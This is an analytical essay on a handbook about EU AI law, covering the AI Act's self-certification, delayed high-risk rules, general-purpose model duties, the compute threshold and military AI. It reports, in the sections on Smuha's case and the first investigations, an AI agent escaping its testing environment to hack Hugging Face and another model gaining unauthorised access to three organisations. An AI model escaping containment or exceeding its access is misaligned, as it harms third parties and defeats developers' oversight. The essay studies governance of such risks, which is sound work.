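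They also object that the standards are under copyright, so people must pay to read them. The Court of Justice weakened this objection on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*, after two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The court held that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, so it annulled the Commission's refusal. It didn't rule that standards lose their copyright, or order the standards bodies to publish them free of charge. People can now request a harmonised standard from the Commission instead of paying for it, with a good chance of success, but looking up the law online would still be better.

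### The evidence from toys and breast implants

Smuha and Yeung's main evidence against self-certification is a study by Larson and Jordan. It compares toy recalls in the United States, which requires independent verification, with those in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Larson and Jordan conclude that self-assessment fails to keep non-compliant products off the market. Smuha and Yeung add that earlier studies found higher rates of worker injury under self-assessment.

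A recall requires someone to find the fault, so the large difference in recalls doesn't directly measure how many dangerous toys are on sale. If two markets each contain 100 dangerous toys, and inspectors find 90 in one and 10 in the other, the market with the better inspectors will have nine times as many recalls. The EU and the United States may also differ in their safety limits and in what they record as a recall. The study is a reason to be suspicious of self-certification, but it can't establish how much harm self-certification causes.

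The result is even harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can find lead in a toy, but a rejected job applicant rarely sees how a CV-screening tool ranked everyone else. If authorities withdrew very few of these tools, that could mean either that the tools were fair or that nobody had noticed they were unfair.

The other example concerns the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone although EU law required medical-grade material. According to Smuha and Yeung, about 40,000 women received them in France, and possibly ten times more in Europe and worldwide. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants. PIP had chosen a procedure under which the certifier audited the company's quality management system and didn't have to inspect the implants.

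The PIP scandal shows that a company can pass an audit of its procedures while selling a dangerous product, and the AI Act also relies heavily on such procedures. But PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and one scandal can't show how often certification fails. Annex VII of the Act provides a partial safeguard by giving notified bodies access to a provider's data sets and requiring them to run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, but this doesn't help with a CV tool, which never goes to a notified body.

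The toy study favours outside certification, but outside certification failed in the PIP case. Together, the two examples support an independent examination of the product itself. An examiner could test a CV tool much as the campaign group tested Upstart, with applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity. The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to do this before the tool goes on sale.

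### Replies from the Act's defenders

Some people who worked on the Act think the product-safety model suits AI better than its critics believe. One participant in the negotiations defended it in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, shortly before the Act's official publication in July 2024. According to the article, the final law goes beyond product safety because it contains bans, a right to an explanation and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The participant also argued that standards can keep up with technology better than legislation can, and that the people who write them know what works. The third main argument was that authorities can act wherever a non-compliant product is sold, whereas under the GDPR many cases against large technology companies pile up in Ireland, where those companies have their European headquarters.

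The point about enforcement is the most persuasive, because it identifies a practical advantage the Act has over the law that Smuha and Yeung expect people to rely on instead. The rights assessment will help job applicants less. It is compulsory only for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, so an ordinary employer can use a CV tool without one.

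The negotiator also concedes that market surveillance staff may lack the skills to assess AI, and that the Act has a "major flaw" in its reliance on a system's intended purpose. A provider can easily claim that it intended its product for a use that isn't on the high-risk list. If an employer then asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the employer can itself become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with duties that few employers could meet.

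Bryson (2025), a computer scientist who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls it "rock-solid" in *From Definition to Regulation* and defends the legitimacy of the process that produced it. Smuha and Yeung, arguing against the Act, quote her remark that even useful software standards are "ripe for regulatory capture". The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a law is well made and still worry about who will write its standards.

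Like Smuha and Yeung, Malik and Solaiman (2025) argue in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* that the Act may inherit the limitations of product-safety law. They also criticise the overlapping roles of the Commission and its AI Office.

### The high-risk rules in December 2026

Smuha and Yeung expected no evidence of the Act's effectiveness until the end of 2026. That evidence will now take at least another year, because the main high-risk rules have been postponed. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act without them on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before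 the original deadline. The rules for Annex III systems such as CV tools now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union blames the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

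The delay supports the chapter's claim that the standards are not voluntary in practice. If providers could have complied without them, the EU would have had less reason to wait. The delay doesn't show whether the standards will protect fundamental rights. The one finished standard covers providers' quality management systems, the kind of internal control that Smuha and Yeung think regulators trust too much, but it would be unfair to judge the whole set by the first standard.

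Critics who think the Act is too strict are also dissatisfied with the amendments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. The reforms she wants are nearly the opposite of those proposed in the handbook, but a later deadline would achieve neither.

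The postponement also enlarges an exemption for older systems. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules don't apply to a system on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that launches a CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Software changes often, so many providers will probably lose the exemption soon, but they will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

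## The handbook on general-purpose and advanced AI

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. No chapter of the handbook is devoted to these models. Readers have to piece together the book's position from Smuha's introduction and concluding remarks, a short section of chapter 12, and comments in the chapters on philosophy and war.

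### Smuha's case that people can govern AI

In the introduction, Smuha argues against treating AI as entirely new. Earlier inventions also struck people as groundbreaking, and societies learned to govern them, sometimes after failing first. She thinks the belief that AI is unique suits those who want no rules, because it lets them ignore these lessons. The belief also makes AI seem almost magical, although AI consists of code, data, processors and data centres that people build and can regulate.

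Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this view. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Few earlier tools could do that, though there are some parallels, such as computer worms that spread further than their makers intended and pathogens that escape from laboratories. Smuha's advice to learn from the past therefore still holds, but the most useful precedent may not be the one the EU chose. The AI Act is modelled on rules for products such as toys, whereas laboratories follow containment rules long before anyone has a product to sell.

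Smuha also denies that protection and innovation have to conflict. Innovation is valuable only if it makes people's lives better, so a society may reject the kinds that threaten its values, and rules can steer developers towards the rest. The principle is sound but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same skill can be useful and dangerous. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls such systems dual-use technology that can strengthen cyber-attacks. A model that finds security holes for a company's defenders can also find them for an attacker. When regulators can't keep the defensive use without also allowing the attacks, someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

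Third, she claims that a law's quality matters more than how quickly it is made. She admits that the Commission's 2021 proposal didn't mention generative AI, which boomed less than two years later, but points out that many Roman laws lasted for centuries. Laws written in general terms can cover things their drafters never imagined.

AI has moved fast since the contributors wrote. In chapter 1 of Smuha's handbook, Meert, De Laet and De Raedt explain that ChatGPT may confidently direct a driver from one street into another that doesn't connect with it, because it has no concept of a street. About a year and a half after the book came out, AI agents were escaping test environments on their own. The Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough to cover such agents, although its drafters can't have foreseen these hacks. That supports Smuha's view, as does the main legal obstacle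 to action against the two companies, an exclusion for research, because legislators chose that wording and a faster procedure would not have removed it. But speed mattered too, since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

In her concluding remarks, Smuha adds that people give up their agency when they see AI as a force that overtakes society and leaves it to "run behind the facts". She calls this idea wrong and dangerous, because humans still make AI. The Commission's new powers are evidence for her view, but they also show its limits, because "society" is not one actor. The EU can keep an American company's model off its own market, but it can't stop the company from training it in the United States. A developer may also fear that its competitors won't slow down if it does. The question is then who can act together, and this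 is where the book most needs the study of international organisations that Smuha says it lacks.

### The duties of model providers

General-purpose models are hard to classify under a law that sorts AI by its use. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes, and left the details to the Commission. The Parliament wanted duties for the models themselves. Gstrein and colleagues explain that it hoped developers would then find problems such as language bias early, whatever was later built on the model. The subject was among the most disputed in the negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

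The Parliament largely got its way. Smuha and Yeung explain that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of this. A model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a systemic risk, whether or not it is open-source, and its provider has further duties:

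- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to keep the model secure

Smuha and Yeung object that providers may carry out these evaluations themselves and that nobody needs a licence to release a model. They don't propose a licensing scheme, but elsewhere in the chapter they contrast the Act's high-risk rules with the EU's rules for medicines, calling the Act permissive and medicines law precautionary.

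The first objection needs updating because in July 2025, five months after the handbook appeared, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that spells out the duties of model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also report on their models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. But the companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, the same discretion that Smuha and Yeung criticise in the high-risk rules.

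Public supervision is also stronger here than for a CV-screening tool. The AI Office can demand information from a provider and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The chapter's criticism of meta-regulation is about high-risk systems and applies only partly to these models. Gstrein and colleagues are more hopeful and see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they say its success depends on enforcement.

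### What the 10^25 threshold measures

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Smuha and Yeung mistakenly describe this as a threshold for the size of the training data. Article 51(2) sets the threshold by the computation used for training, which depends on the size of the model as well as on the data.

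A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes roughly 6 × its parameters × its training tokens operations. Parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
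|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The second and third models are trained on the same amount of data, but only the second exceeds the threshold. The rule estimates only the computation used in the main training run, while the Act's threshold applies to cumulative computation, so later fine-tuning can also push a model over it.

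The mistake doesn't affect Smuha and Yeung's main complaint that the threshold is "rather arbitrary" because many models below it can also pose systemic risks. They cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who observed in 2023 that the industry was moving towards smaller but more powerful models. If such models are exempt from the extra duties, the burden shifts to the companies that build products on them. Smuha and Yeung add that even simple rule-based systems can cause large-scale harm, so they see little reason to limit systemic risk to general-purpose models.

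Any single number would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers can estimate computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The threshold is also less rigid than the complaint suggests, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold without new legislation. This answers much of the objection, provided that the AI Office notices a dangerous small model in time. Providers have to report only models that cross the threshold.

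### Advanced AI in the book's vocabulary

Four terms are common in debates about the risks of highly capable AI. The introduction, the concluding remarks and the chapters on philosophy, the AI Act and war are the most likely places for them, and their main texts and the notes to the AI Act chapter use them as follows:

| Term | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "existential" | Chapter 12, in a footnote | A concern listed in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines |
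| "superintelligence" | Nowhere | – |
| "alignment" | Chapter 12 | Agreement between the EU's and the OECD's definitions of AI |
| "general intelligence" | Chapter 2, twice | A minority research aim, and the ability to reflect on goals |

In the footnote, Smuha and Yeung recall that the guidelines listed some critical concerns, including autonomous weapons and "longer-term concerns", which people now often call existential risks. They don't discuss whether these longer-term concerns are justified. Alignment in the technical sense, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, doesn't come up.

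Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, comes closest to the subject. He distinguishes AI as a set of computing methods from AI as the older ambition to create intelligent agents, and writes that a minority in the field wants to return to that ambition under the name of artificial general intelligence. He finished the draft in July 2023, and the published chapter keeps this claim. It may have been true of researchers as a whole, but OpenAI had already made general intelligence its mission, and the aims of a few rich companies now matter more than how many researchers share them.

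Müller defines intelligence as the ability to pursue goals flexibly. A fly keeps bumping into a window, a chimpanzee might realise that a stone can break the glass, and a human might find the key and use the door. Alignment is a problem because an agent can be intelligent in this sense whatever its goals are, so a machine could become very good at reaching a goal that nobody would want it to reach.

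Müller then quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that AI researchers build optimising machines and give them objectives. Russell thinks this is dangerous because people may specify the wrong objective. Müller instead asks whether a machine could have real goals that it values after reflection. He argues that a machine without such reflection would not be a moral agent. He also thinks that general intelligence includes the ability to consider which goals one should pursue.

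A machine that could reflect on its goals might reject a harmful one, but it might also keep it, and a machine that can't reflect may still be dangerous. Müller is more cautious about predictions. He says we don't yet know what machine learning means for the future of AI, and his remark that more data may suddenly make these systems much better has held up well.

The handbook's near-silence on long-term risk is partly reasonable. AI already harms people, as Smuha stresses, and a book about fundamental rights should probably start with those harms. Her concluding remarks also acknowledge "unknown unknowns", especially over the longer term. But chapter 12 is a guide to the AI Act, and the Act's preamble discusses systemic risks such as help with making biological weapons, loss of control over models that don't follow human intent, and models that copy themselves. Students who rely on the chapter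 will learn what the extra duties are without learning the purpose of many of them.

### AI in war

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. Yordanova's chapter therefore turns to international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. For example, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

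Yordanova doubts that a machine can make such judgements. To decide whether destroying a piece of equipment justifies killing two civilians, a system would need a numerical value for each, and she thinks it extremely hard, if not impossible, to assign one. She also argues that current models don't understand context and that attackers can easily fool computer vision. The difficulty of assigning a value to civilian lives is the better reason for the human oversight she calls for, because it will remain, while the technical weaknesses may shrink as models improve.

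Yordanova is sceptical of the public debate about "killer robots" because it draws attention away from people's conduct and from more common military uses of AI, such as surveillance, cyberwarfare and intelligence analysis. States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2019, the expert group under a United Nations weapons convention produced eleven non-binding guiding principles. She expects some armies would use autonomous weapons even if states banned them, and would rather build existing law into the design and use of military AI.

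The chapter says little about general-purpose models, which armies can use as easily as companies can. The AI Act's military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a provider that sells the same model to armies and the public still has to meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements don't govern what an army does with its own military version.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

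The AI Office soon used its new powers. On 14 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the office had requested information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin, one question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

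Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The dispute is about whether the Act applies to the two incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Stanciuc's account also gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

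The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission much, because a developer whose agent escapes into the real world never meant to test it there. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if the models, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues after release.

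Smuha and Yeung had called the Act's exclusion of research a "substantive gap", but their concern was research projects that harm people and never come before a university ethics committee. They also mention in a footnote, without comment, that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release.

So they identified the gap but did not foresee the harm it might allow. The gap follows from the product-safety approach they criticise throughout the chapter, since product law mainly covers what companies sell. The incidents of 2026 suggest a further objection to that approach, namely that a capable model can do harm before it has any customers.

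### Institutional reform or approval before release

Smuha's outlook resembles that of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think the speed at which AI changes the world will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities, and they call for institutional reform and a more resilient society. Smuha would probably agree with most of this. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, while Smuha leaves open whether the present boom will be followed by more breakthroughs or by another "AI winter", a period of falling investment and interest. That was a fair way to introduce the subject in early 2025, but it gives regulators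 little idea of what to prepare for.

Others want the government to approve advanced models before developers release them. The MONITOR Act, a bill by US senator Adam Schiff described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), would require this, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Chapter 12 leans towards this approach, criticising the EU for requiring neither a licence nor an outside audit, although Smuha's introduction leaves more open which kinds of rules AI needs.

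Requiring approval before release would address the concern, raised in the chapter, that companies judge their own models. But it would also give a few officials great power over a technology they may not understand well, and delay useful models along with dangerous ones. It might not have protected Hugging Face either, because the agent that broke in was still being tested. To prevent such a break-in, the rules would also have to cover how developers train and contain their models.
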